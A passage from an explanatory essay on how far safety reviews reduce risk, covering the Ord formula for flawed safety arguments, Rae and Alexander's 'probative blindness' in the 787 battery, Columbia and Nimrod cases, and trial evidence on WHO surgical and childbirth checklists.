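| Original argument | 10^-12 | 1 in 1,000 | 10^-6 | 1.001 × 10^-9 |
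| Second review finds no flaw | 10^-12 | 1 in 2,000 | 10^-6 | 0.501 × 10^-9 |
| Lower argued risk | 10^-15 | 1 in 1,000 | 10^-6 | 1.000 × 10^-9 |
| Higher risk if flawed | 10^-12 | 1 in 1,000 | 10^-3 | 1,000 × 10^-9 |

With a world population of 6.5 billion, the figure Ord and colleagues used, the second review cuts expected deaths from 6.5 to 3.3. Objectivists will correctly reply that the review has not saved three people, because the collisions are as harmless or as dangerous as they were before it.

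Objectivists can also use this arithmetic to argue that a review does not lower the evidential risk on average. Before the second team starts work, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that it will find a flaw, which would raise the risk to one in a million. A clean result would lower the risk, but the average over both possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is 1.001 × 10^-9, the same as before the review.

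Error rates in published research give a rough idea of how often safety arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. Small slips are more common. In a passage on the difficulty of estimating risks, Hansson multiplies 1/500 by 1/500 and gets 1/25,000 instead of 1/250,000. The chance of a slip grows with the length of the argument. One safety argument for RHIC took about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

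That argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the survival of planets and stars as evidence that natural collisions were harmless. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions destroyed most planets, any observers would still find themselves on one that had survived. They corrected the argument and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

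The RHIC case shows that experts can miss a flaw and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The risk if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is therefore the most important number and the hardest to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculated that for the LHC it would have to be below 0.15%, if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure, and they concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the 2008 report.

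That seems too pessimistic about the black-hole argument. A disaster would require more than one step to be wrong. Space would need extra dimensions of the right kind, and the black holes would have to be stable, uncharged and fast-growing, yet not have destroyed the stars that astronomers see. Ord and colleagues themselves praise this layered structure because each part still gives some protection if the one before it fails. A figure well under 0.15% is easy to believe, but it is a judgement that no experiment short of running the collider could have tested directly.

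Ord and colleagues argue that when a safety argument puts the risk close to zero, doubt about the argument should raise the estimate rather than lower it, because almost any other figure is higher. They also deny that their reasoning would forbid everything. Dropping a pencil might somehow end the world, but they reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A new collider is different because somebody has described a way it might do harm.

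### Counting uncertainty as part of safety

The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that safety depends on how bad the possible harm is, how probable it is, and how uncertain we are about our estimates, so it is not a fact about the machine alone. Möller had already concluded in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate made with incomplete knowledge. Möller proposed an "intersubjective" concept instead, roughly one that rests on what people can jointly establish and not on any one person's opinion. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), developed such a concept for use in public decisions.

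Suppose engineers estimate that each of two power stations has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a year. The estimate for the first station comes from decades of records, and the estimate for the second comes from a single calculation. On this account, the first station is safer. If reviewers then check the calculation for the second station and reach the same figure with much more confidence, that station becomes safer by definition, even though nothing in it has physically changed.

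Engineering practice gives this view some support. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) describes Sweden's plan to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay, and bury them in deep rock. The full set of barriers is unnecessary by the usual calculations, but engineers want it in case a canister fails for a reason nobody included in them.

But the extra barriers have a simpler explanation, which requires no new definition of safety. Engineers know that they make mistakes and that unlikely failures sometimes happen, so they add protection where the stakes are high. Unlike a review, an extra barrier physically contains the waste if the canister leaks. Hansson concedes that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, a goal about knowledge, though one that helps people make better practical decisions.

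The risk researcher Terje Aven has another objection. If risk is only probability multiplied by severity, then safety does have to be more than the opposite of risk. But Aven would include uncertainty in the definition of risk, which makes low risk and high safety the same thing again. Official usage often treats the two words as opposites. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, quotes a 2018 Society for Risk Analysis glossary that describes safety as "the antonym of risk".

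Aven's and Möller's definitions of risk both include uncertainty, but neither makes risk a feeling. Under both, a sedative can calm a nervous passenger without making the flight safer. In a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), Aven listed "risk is the same as risk perception" among the statements that people in the field often debate, but agreeing with Aven or Möller about uncertainty does not require accepting that statement.

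A definition of safety based on evidence has trouble with confident mistakes. People believed that the *Titanic* was unsinkable because four of its sixteen compartments could flood without danger, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Möller could reply that the evidence in 1912 left far more uncertainty than people admitted. But even if the evidence had been excellent, most of us would say that the ship had never been safe and that people had been wrong about it. That judgment requires a concept of safety that doesn't depend on what anybody knew.

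Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. After the review of the second power station, everyone can agree that the equipment and the estimate are unchanged and that the estimate has better support. Möller would call the station safer, Aven would say that the risk had fallen, and an objectivist would say that neither the safety nor the risk had changed. The engineers who run the station have no reason to act differently depending on who is right.

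How much weight people give to uncertainty after making their best estimate does affect decisions. An owner who considers only expected harm would pay nothing for a review that could not change the plan, but one who regards uncertainty as a lack of safety might pay for it, and might pay extra for the station with decades of records.

Another practical disagreement is whether to put a number on the chance that a risk calculation is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. A risk analyst calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved and recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep them because the calculation may be wrong. He also doubts that anyone could adjust a calculation to allow for its own possible errors.

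The formula from Ord and colleagues gives a rough way to account for the chance that a safety analysis is wrong. Suppose the analyst put the chance of sinking at one in a billion. Allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking if it is. The total chance of sinking is then about one in a million, and the cost per life saved by lifeboats drops to about $1 million, which many governments would pay. In this case the formula supports the same choice as Hansson's engineer. It would not if the lifeboats cost ten thousand times as much, since the formula always implies some price at which to leave them out.

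The choice of words can still do harm if it hides how a company spends its money. A shipping line that counted knowledge as safety could spend its whole safety budget on rechecking hull calculations and report an improvement every year. If every reviewer missed an error and a ship sank because of it, the passengers would need lifeboats that the company had not paid for.

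## The view that much safety review produces false assurance

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston airport. Nine days later a battery of the same model failed on a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Before the 787 entered service, engineers had tested the battery design, and both Boeing and the US aviation regulator had reviewed the safety analysis. The battery manufacturer also scanned the finished cells for flaws. People took all of these checks as reasons for confidence, but none of them revealed the danger.

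Sceptics can accept that finding no defect in a thorough review is evidence of safety, but they think many real reviews would have found no defect even if there was one. Such a review can do more harm than no review, because owners who know that nobody has looked for defects still have a reason to be careful.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander distinguish three purposes of safety work: "ensurance" (improving a system), "assessment" (learning how safe it is) and "assurance" (demonstrating its safety). Assessment and assurance often go together, as when an engineer tests a battery to learn about it and then sends the results to a regulator as proof that it is safe. Rae and Alexander write that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would have revealed danger equally well. When that assumption is false, they call the activity "probatively blind" ("probative"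 means tending to prove something), because it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems.

In the extreme case, a review is equally likely to find nothing whether or not a defect exists, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence of safety. Probative blindness depends on how and where a technique is used, so a method that works well in one factory can be probatively blind in another.

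Rae and Alexander looked for examples in the official investigations of four cases: the 787 battery failures, the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the 2010 blowout on the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig, and the deaths of four workers in an Australian home insulation programme. They listed every safety activity in the documents and checked each one against four rival explanations:

- Nobody actually carried out the activity.
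- It alerted people to the danger, but they didn't respond effectively.
- Nobody intended it to reveal anything.
- It had no connection with the cause of the accident.

They counted an activity as probatively blind only if none of these fitted, so a warning that managers understood and ignored doesn't count. Because witnesses' memories change after an accident, Rae and Alexander preferred to infer beliefs from what people did at the time, assuming those people had acted reasonably given what they believed.

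### The 787 battery

Each 787 battery has eight lithium-ion cells. A short circuit inside a cell can cause "thermal runaway", an uncontrollable rise in heat and pressure. In Boston all eight cells overheated this way, which shows why it was important for the designers to determine whether runaway in one cell would spread to the others.

In November 2006, the Japanese manufacturer GS Yuasa tested whether a short circuit in one battery cell would affect the others by driving a steel nail through one cell of a prototype. The damaged cell gave off smoke, and its neighbours grew hotter but did not vent. Boeing relied on this result when it concluded that a short circuit would affect only one cell. The companies later told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that they had done other nail tests, but no records were available. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) lists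 several ways in which the documented test differed from real use: the battery was not the final design, was not electrically grounded as it would be in an aircraft, and was far below its maximum operating temperature of 70°C.

American and Japanese investigators ran five more nail tests after the failures:

| Test | Temperature | Battery grounded? | Did runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
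| American | 11–14°C | Yes | No |
| American | 70°C | No | Yes, to every cell |
| Japanese | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese | 70°C | Yes | Yes |

Thermal runaway spread in three of the six tests, but not in the ones most like GS Yuasa's. Six tests are too few to separate the effects of heat and grounding, but they suggest that a dangerous battery had a good chance of passing the original test, so its clean result was weak evidence of safety. Repeating the test under the same conditions might have produced only more clean results. Reviewers could have noticed this problem before the later fires by comparing the test conditions with those on the aircraft.

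GS Yuasa also scanned the inside of its finished cells for bad welds and stray debris, and rejected fewer than 1% of them. NTSB investigators found that the images were too coarse to show individual layers of the cell's windings, so small pieces of debris might not be visible either. The company said it had not known this. The investigators' own scans showed wrinkled windings, which can lead to short circuits and which GS Yuasa had no process for detecting. A low rejection rate can mean that the cells are good or that the inspection is poor. The NTSB considered both explanations and, after seeing how the factory made the cells, attributed the low rate to poor inspection.

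Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. (Rae and Alexander mistakenly give the figure as one in ten billion.) Two batteries failed in the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours. If Boeing's prediction had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

The prediction came from some 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. If that many cells ran day and night, they would complete 100 million hours of operation in less than a year, and the NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's statistical method was normal for the industry. But the investigators found no documented comparison between the conditions the industrial cells faced and those on an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini's argument from a developer's track record depends on the same kind of comparison.

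Later reviewers mostly built on this work. Thales, the contractor between GS Yuasa and Boeing, used the manufacturer's figures in its analysis. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the regulator reviewed a document that all three companies had endorsed. Rae and Alexander call this an "inverted pyramid" resting on a few inadequate tests. Thales had also audited the factory twice before the fires and found 11 discrepancies, none directly about cell production. After the fires, Boeing sent its own auditors to the suppliers, and they found 17 breaches of its requirements. Expecting to find problems may have helped them, although many of these breaches concerned procedures and communication too.

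The companies did respond to some failures. They redesigned the battery after a prototype caught fire in 2006 and again after a cell vented during a test in 2009. But both redesigns mainly changed how the battery was charged, and the companies kept relying on a crucial assumption they had barely tested, that a short circuit would stay within one cell.

### Foam on the space shuttle

NASA's design rules prohibited the shuttle's external fuel tank from shedding debris, but its insulating foam came off on most flights. In October 2002 a large piece broke away from the left "bipod ramp", a block of foam near a point where the tank attached to the shuttle, and damaged a booster rocket. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam from the same place hit *Columbia*'s wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing the seven astronauts aboard.

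NASA had reviewed the foam problem between those two flights. At a meeting on 31 October 2002, its safety office reported a 99% probability that the next flight would lose no foam from that area. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) calls the calculation behind this a "sleight-of-hand effort". The calculation covered 61 flights and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to lose foam. The 99% presumably came from counting one loss among 122 ramps, a rate of 0.8%.

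The Board identified three problems with this calculation. Nobody had seen the right ramp lose foam, so including it lowered the calculated rate for the left ramp. The safety office also left out three known losses by starting its count after they occurred, and it counted flights without usable pictures as flights with no foam loss.

After the accident, the Board found seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with good pictures, or about 10%. That comparison is slightly unfair to the safety office, because the seven losses include the one on *Columbia*'s last flight and two that NASA had overlooked. But the four losses on record in October 2002 still amount to nearly 6% of the 71 flights with good pictures up to then.

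These figures don't give the chance of losing a shuttle, which also depended on how likely a piece of foam was to do fatal damage. NASA's managers were reassured because no shuttle had yet suffered such damage, but four foam losses without a disaster were very weak evidence that fatal damage was unlikely. If each foam loss had had a 50% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would have been a 6% chance of surviving all four.

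While *Columbia* was in orbit, a team of engineers assessed the damage with a program called Crater, and it predicted a dangerous amount. Nobody had validated Crater for a strike like this one, and the team believed it overestimated damage, so they judged the damage acceptable. They weren't confident in that conclusion and asked for images of the wing, but nobody passed on the request. Managers eventually heard the conclusion with much of the doubt removed. Rae and Alexander therefore consider the engineers' work informative in itself and attribute the blindness to what happened as the result moved up the organisation.

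Rae and Alexander's reading of the October meeting is less secure. NASA's head of safety questioned the case for flying, and those present agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". NASA defines an accepted risk as a known threat that managers tolerate, while the older label means there is no threat to the crew. This looks like a change of belief, so the review might belong with the warnings that people understood but did not act on. However, Rae and Alexander considered that interpretation of NASA's foam reviews and found no direct evidence for it, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA had come to blur the two labels. The managers' approval of the launch can't settle the matter, because they could have approved it whether they now saw a small danger or still saw none.

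### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Britain's best-known example of false assurance is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked on to a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier, and the original manufacturer had recently spent four years writing a safety case for the aircraft.

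In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded that the people who prepared the safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. The work was meant to document that confidence. QinetiQ, a company acting as independent adviser, approved the safety case and, in Haddon-Cave's judgement, shared responsibility for it.

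Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials still accepted it as complete during a PowerPoint presentation "on a warm afternoon", and people treated it as though it had found the aircraft safe. The engineers and crews who worked with the Nimrod had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

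Haddon-Cave described a wider culture of "paper safety" in which consultants produced long documents that no one used. Similar complaints had come up in an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

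Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The inquiry recommended keeping them, making them shorter, and having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. It also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would not start by assuming safety. Rae and Alexander doubt that the new name would help much, but they agree that setting out to demonstrate safety produces different work from setting out to investigate it.

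### How a review comes to be blind

Some of the reviews in Rae and Alexander's study missed the hazard, while in others people found it and explained it away. On the *Deepwater Horizon*, the crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure should have stayed low if the seal was sound, but it kept rising. The crew attributed this to a supposed "bladder effect" and tried again through a different pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they counted the test as a pass, even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

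Repeating a failed test until it passes makes a clean result much less informative. Suppose a test catches 80% of defects. If the testers accept a pass on any of three independent attempts, a defective system will get through 49% of the time instead of 20%.

A review can also leave people knowing less than before. Officials running the Australian insulation programme had heard early on about the need for training and about installers electrocuted in New Zealand. They then held a series of risk workshops, which produced a list of risks that omitted training and workplace safety.

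Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage this kind of failure:

- People already believe strongly that the system is safe.
- Complying with rules has replaced learning about safety as the goal.
- A review counts as successful if it finds no problems.
- Managers want certainty and an end to the matter.
- The reviewers lack the skills or information they need.
- They are cut off from the people who design or operate the system.
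- There is no time or money to fix a problem, or admitting one would be embarrassing.

The last condition is easy to overlook. A team that can't delay a launch has little to gain from finding a reason to delay it, even if its members are honest and competent. Rae and Alexander therefore attribute poor individual work partly to how an organisation has set up the review.

### Safety work as performance

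Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue more radically that the activities organisations carry out in the name of safety are primarily a performance rather than a way to find danger. They call these activities "safety work" and distinguish them from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. Prevented injuries are very hard to measure, so organisations instead offer evidence that they have done safety work.

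Provan and Rae give everyday examples in their talk *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (2020). A worker may do a short risk check before a job because it could prevent an injury, but writing it down serves to show someone later that the check took place. Some companies open meetings with a "safety moment", a brief story or reminder. Rae has never met anyone who seriously believes this makes people safer, and thinks its purpose is to let people show they care. Provan once came across a 26-page procedure for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

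This work can be useful even if it is a performance. Without it, a company couldn't convince regulators and customers that it was doing enough, and they might stop it from operating. Rae also accepts that safety work sometimes makes "a big and important difference", but says it is very hard to point to a particular risk assessment and show what it changed.

Other scholars had made related arguments about audits and plans. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued that auditors were increasingly checking organisations' own systems of control instead of the work the systems were meant to control. Organisations then made themselves easy to audit, and the public gained comfort without learning much. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans for disasters that nobody really knows how to handle, such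 as a huge oil spill. He thought their main function was to persuade people that experts were in control.

If these theories are right, better scanners and more realistic nail tests will achieve less than engineers hope, because an organisation that needs a certificate more than it needs the truth has little reason to pay for a test it might fail. But the theories only explain why empty reviews would survive. They don't show that most reviews are empty, since a useful review would also produce a certificate.

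### What accidents cannot show

The main cases for false assurance all come from investigations of failures, so they are a poor guide to how often clean reviews mislead people. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 systems are defective. If owners repair every system that fails review, reviewers who catch 80% of defects pass 920 systems, 20 of them defective, while reviewers who catch 10% pass 990, 90 of them defective. Since only defective systems cause accidents in this example, an investigator who looked only at accidents would find that a clean review came before every one, whichever reviewers were used. But a clean result is wrong 1 time in 46 with the better reviewers and 1 time in 11 with the others. To tell which reviewers were used, the investigator would also have to examine the systems that never had an accident.

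Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Rae and Alexander acknowledge this and present their explanations as "cautious hypotheses". They chose large disasters because the evidence was accessible, and did not compare them with projects that went well. That makes it hard to accept their suggestion that the conditions for blindness may be present in most organisations that run safety-critical systems. It may be true, but strong belief in safety, for example, is presumably also common in organisations whose systems are safe.

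Rae has since become more critical of this kind of evidence. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, call accidents the "least useful objects of investigation" for safety researchers and propose studying ordinary work instead. They also complain that, after more than twenty years of academic discussion, there is little to no research on whether safety cases make systems safer. This gap weakens both the claim that safety cases work and the claim that most of them are worthless.

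The case studies establish that false assurance can occur in expensive projects with skilled engineers and several layers of review. They also reveal weaknesses that people could have found beforehand, such as a scanner that couldn't show small debris.

Rae and Alexander's way of identifying probative blindness has another difficulty. They define it in terms of excessive confidence, but in practice they test whether the organisation's beliefs stayed the same. Suppose a system is safe, its owners already have good reason to think so, and a thorough review confirms it. Their beliefs hardly change, so the test seems to class the review as probatively blind even though it did its job. The test could also miss a worthless review that makes nervous owners confident, because their beliefs do change.

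Rae and Alexander chose this test because people can usually judge only in hindsight whether a belief about safety was correct. They say they are most concerned about beliefs that turn out to be dangerously wrong. In the accident study, they counted only activities linked to a contributing cause of the accident, so every review they faulted had a real problem to find. The objection therefore largely doesn't apply to their four cases.

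The protection disappears in ordinary work, where no accident has revealed what a review missed. For such settings, they suggest asking how often safety activities lead to significant changes in design or operation. That frequency depends heavily on how many defects there are. Reviewers who catch 10% of defects would report 10 in a fleet with 100 defective systems, and so would appear more useful than reviewers who catch 80% but report only 8 because their fleet has 10 defective systems.

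A fairer test is whether the review would have reported a defect if there had been one. GS Yuasa could have tested this by putting a few specks of metal in a spare cell and checking whether its inspectors could see them on the scan.

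## The view that reviews work by changing what people do, and the evidence on checklists

On 30 October 1935 a prototype bomber, Boeing's Model 299, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed. Two of the crew died. Investigators found no mechanical fault; the crew had forgotten to release a lock that holds the tail controls still while the aircraft is parked. Pilots responded by writing checklists for each stage of a flight, so that somebody would think about the lock before every take-off. The aircraft later went into mass production as the B-17.

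A pilot who runs through the list and finds the lock on will release it and take off. This makes the flight safer, although nobody has reported a defect. Some people think reviews do much of their good in this way. Staff prepare because they know somebody will ask questions. They pause when they would otherwise hurry, mention doubts they might have kept to themselves, and correct slips as they go.

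Objectivists can accept all of this. The safety of a surgical operation depends on what the team does, including going through a checklist. This kind of review can therefore lower the actual risk as well as the evidential risk, whereas reviewing a magnet doesn't make it stronger.

### Why the form records no fault

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist includes a question about whether the team has given antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. Suppose staff forget them in 100 of 1,000 operations. In 80 of those cases, the question reminds staff to give the drug before somebody ticks the box. In the other 20, somebody wrongly answers yes. The hospital ends up with 1,000 ticked boxes and no recorded faults, even though 80 patients received antibiotics they would otherwise have missed.

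A hospital where staff tick the box without asking the question also has 1,000 ticks, but 100 of its patients go without antibiotics. An auditor who had only the forms couldn't tell the two hospitals apart.

Preparation is even harder to see in written records. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) report in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* that three of the eight hospitals they studied had to change where they gave antibiotics when they adopted the checklist. Hospitals had often given them on the ward, where delays were frequent, and the checklist encouraged staff to give them in the operating room instead. After such a change, the checklist's question about antibiotics may seldom catch an omission because fewer occur.

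Counting the faults found with a checklist is a poor way to measure its value. Researchers have to compare patient outcomes with and without it.

### The surgical checklist

The checklist that Haynes and colleagues tested has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud at three points:

- **Sign in**, before anaesthesia. A nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation, the site and the patient's consent. They check that the site is marked and that a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also cover allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.
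- **Time out**, before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, site and operation again. The surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. Anaesthetists and nurses raise their own concerns. The team then confirms that antibiotics have gone in and that the right scans are on display.
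- **Sign out**, before the patient leaves. A nurse confirms the name of the operation, the counts of needles, sponges and instruments, and the labels on any specimens. The team discusses equipment problems and the patient's recovery.

Haynes and colleagues collected data on patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, then introduced the checklist and collected data on a second group of patients. Urbach and colleagues (2014) used health records from 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, to compare a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with a three-month period afterwards.

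Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) ran a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Five surgical departments began without the checklist and adopted it one at a time, in random order. For most of the trial, some departments had the checklist and others didn't, which helps separate its effect from a general trend.

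| Study | Operations or patients before and after | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 3,083 | 19.9% to 12.4% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |

The complication rates aren't comparable between studies because each study defined and recorded complications differently. The Norwegian death rate of 1.0% covers only patients whose teams completed all three parts of the checklist.

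### How far to trust the three studies

The main weakness of the 2009 study is that it had no control group. Anything else that improved at the eight hospitals during the year would look like an effect of the checklist. Besides the checklist, each hospital also had a local leader, training materials and a visit from the investigators, who had told it where its care was deficient.

People may also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the teams knew about the study either way.

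Results from individual hospitals make it harder to say what the checklist did. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including antibiotics and the sponge count. At one hospital, the share of patients who received all six hardly changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The drop might be due to better communication or to something unrelated to the checklist.

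At another hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest drop of all. No patient there received all six steps in either period, but the share who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That looks much more like an effect of the checklist. Complications at the other seven hospitals still fell from about 10% to 7%.

Better use of antibiotics could account for nearly all of the 45% fall in infections across the eight hospitals, but only if antibiotics work as well as the most favourable research suggests. Proper use rose from 56% to 83%. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which this step alone reduced infections by between 33% and 88%. On those figures, the increase in use would have cut infections by between 11% and 46%.

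The Ontario study also compared hospitals only with their own past, but it was far larger and covered ordinary hospitals rather than volunteers supported by a research team. Its main weakness is that nobody observed the operations. Hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but the researchers couldn't check what hospitals counted as using it.

The Norwegian trial had the best design of the three, but it randomised only the order in which five departments adopted the checklist. Haugen and colleagues did not calculate how alike the results within a department were, so they treated thousands of operations as nearly independent even though a change in one department could affect hundreds of them. The mix of operations also changed, with orthopaedic surgery making up 33% of operations without the checklist and 55% of those with it. After adjusting for specialty, urgency,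 age and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were about twice as high without the checklist.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, criticises the trial for leaving out operations in which teams hadn't followed the whole checklist, about a quarter of the total. Teams may skip items in the most difficult cases, so leaving those out could make the checklist look more effective than it is. The criticism applies to the trial's headline figure, a fall in complications to 11.5%. Haugen and colleagues also reported a rate of 12.4% for all operations after the checklist was introduced, which is still a large improvement.

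Those two figures imply that about 15% of the operations with an incomplete or unused checklist had complications, compared with 19.9% before the checklist was introduced. Partial use may have helped, or teams may have kept some of the habits even when they skipped the form. The departments may also have been improving for other reasons.

The 2016 review describes a smaller trial in India that randomised 700 individual patients. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell, but the total complication rate did not. The same staff could treat patients from both groups, so habits from the checklist may have carried over to operations without it.

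### Explaining the conflict

Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, thought the most likely reason for its result was that teams had not really used the checklist. Interviews with hospital staff make this plausible. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), most participants described reviews of the list as incomplete and inconsistent, and several said staff marked it complete when it wasn't.

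Researchers who watched the checklist in use have found similar problems. Hospitals in Colorado called the checklist standard practice, so Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, sent trained staff to observe its use in ten of them. After 854 observations, they judged compliance suboptimal and found that it differed between surgical specialties. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026) found no completed form for 38% of emergency operations at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal. The team had paused before the first cut in only 67% of these emergency operations.

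This explanation could excuse any disappointing result if people counted a checklist as "really used" only when patients did well. Researchers can avoid that by measuring use separately from results, but few have. More than a decade after hospitals adopted the checklist, the 2022 review *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* found little research on how teams complete it and how that relates to its effect.

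A hospital can also introduce a checklist badly. Ontario's provincial government made hospitals publicly report their use of the checklist, which gave them a reason to fill in forms but did not teach staff to run a good briefing. AHRQ PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* summarises a study of two teaching hospitals that redesigned their checklist and reintroduced it. Staff then completed more items and followed the checklist more faithfully, and an exploratory analysis suggested fewer serious complications.

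Sample size probably explains some of the conflict over deaths. Few patients die after surgery, so even a valuable checklist would prevent only a few deaths in any one study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.6% to 1.0%, researchers would need about 5,600 patients in each group, even if every patient's result were independent. The Norwegian comparison had about 1,800 patients without the checklist and 2,000 with it. Haugen and colleagues had planned the trial around a death rate of 8%, five times the rate they found.

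The Ontario result is harder to explain by sample size. The study's 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. A 20% reduction would be worthwhile, since it would mean about 150 fewer deaths among the patients in the second period. But the interval rules out anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported. The interval for complications rules out a fall of much more than 10%, although health records probably miss some complications that a trained observer would catch.

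The checklist may also achieve less where care is already good, though Norway is an obvious exception. In the 2009 study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in hospitals in poorer countries, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% in richer ones, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, the 2016 review found that complications fell in places with few resources but not clearly in developed countries.

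Surgery may have been getting safer regardless of checklists. Scottish records allow a partial test of this because they include patients who didn't have surgery. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study of more than five million hospital admissions, in which the surgical death rate fell by 36.6% in relative terms after the checklist was introduced. The rate had been falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before then, and it fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were adopting the checklist. Death rates among non-surgical patients showed no such trend, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the programme.

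The combined evidence makes it likely that a checklist reduces complications when trained teams use it, especially if they had been skipping important steps. The evidence that it prevents deaths is weaker. A rule requiring hospitals to submit completed forms is likely to achieve much less.

Opinion still hasn't settled. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) links surgical checklists to fewer complications and deaths across many specialties. Desai (2026), in *With checklists and beyond*, values checklists as prompts but argues that they can't prevent serious incidents on their own.

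### Better practice without fewer deaths

The World Health Organization also has a checklist for childbirth, with 28 practices at four points between admission and discharge. Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices*, pooled three randomised trials from India, Indonesia and Pakistan. The trials assigned whole clinics and hospitals either to use the list, with coaching or monitoring, or to carry on as usual. They covered more than 160,000 mothers and babies, and observers watched about 6,300 births.

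Observers tracked 15 of the practices. Staff in places with the checklist carried out about four more of them at each birth, a rise of 24 percentage points, but Kaplan and colleagues detected no difference in deaths across the full sample.

Even with observers present, staff picked up or consulted the checklist in only 60% of births in India, 54% in Pakistan and 36% in Indonesia. Kaplan and colleagues warn that this patchy use may have hidden a benefit. They found 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births when they looked only at the places and months with observers.

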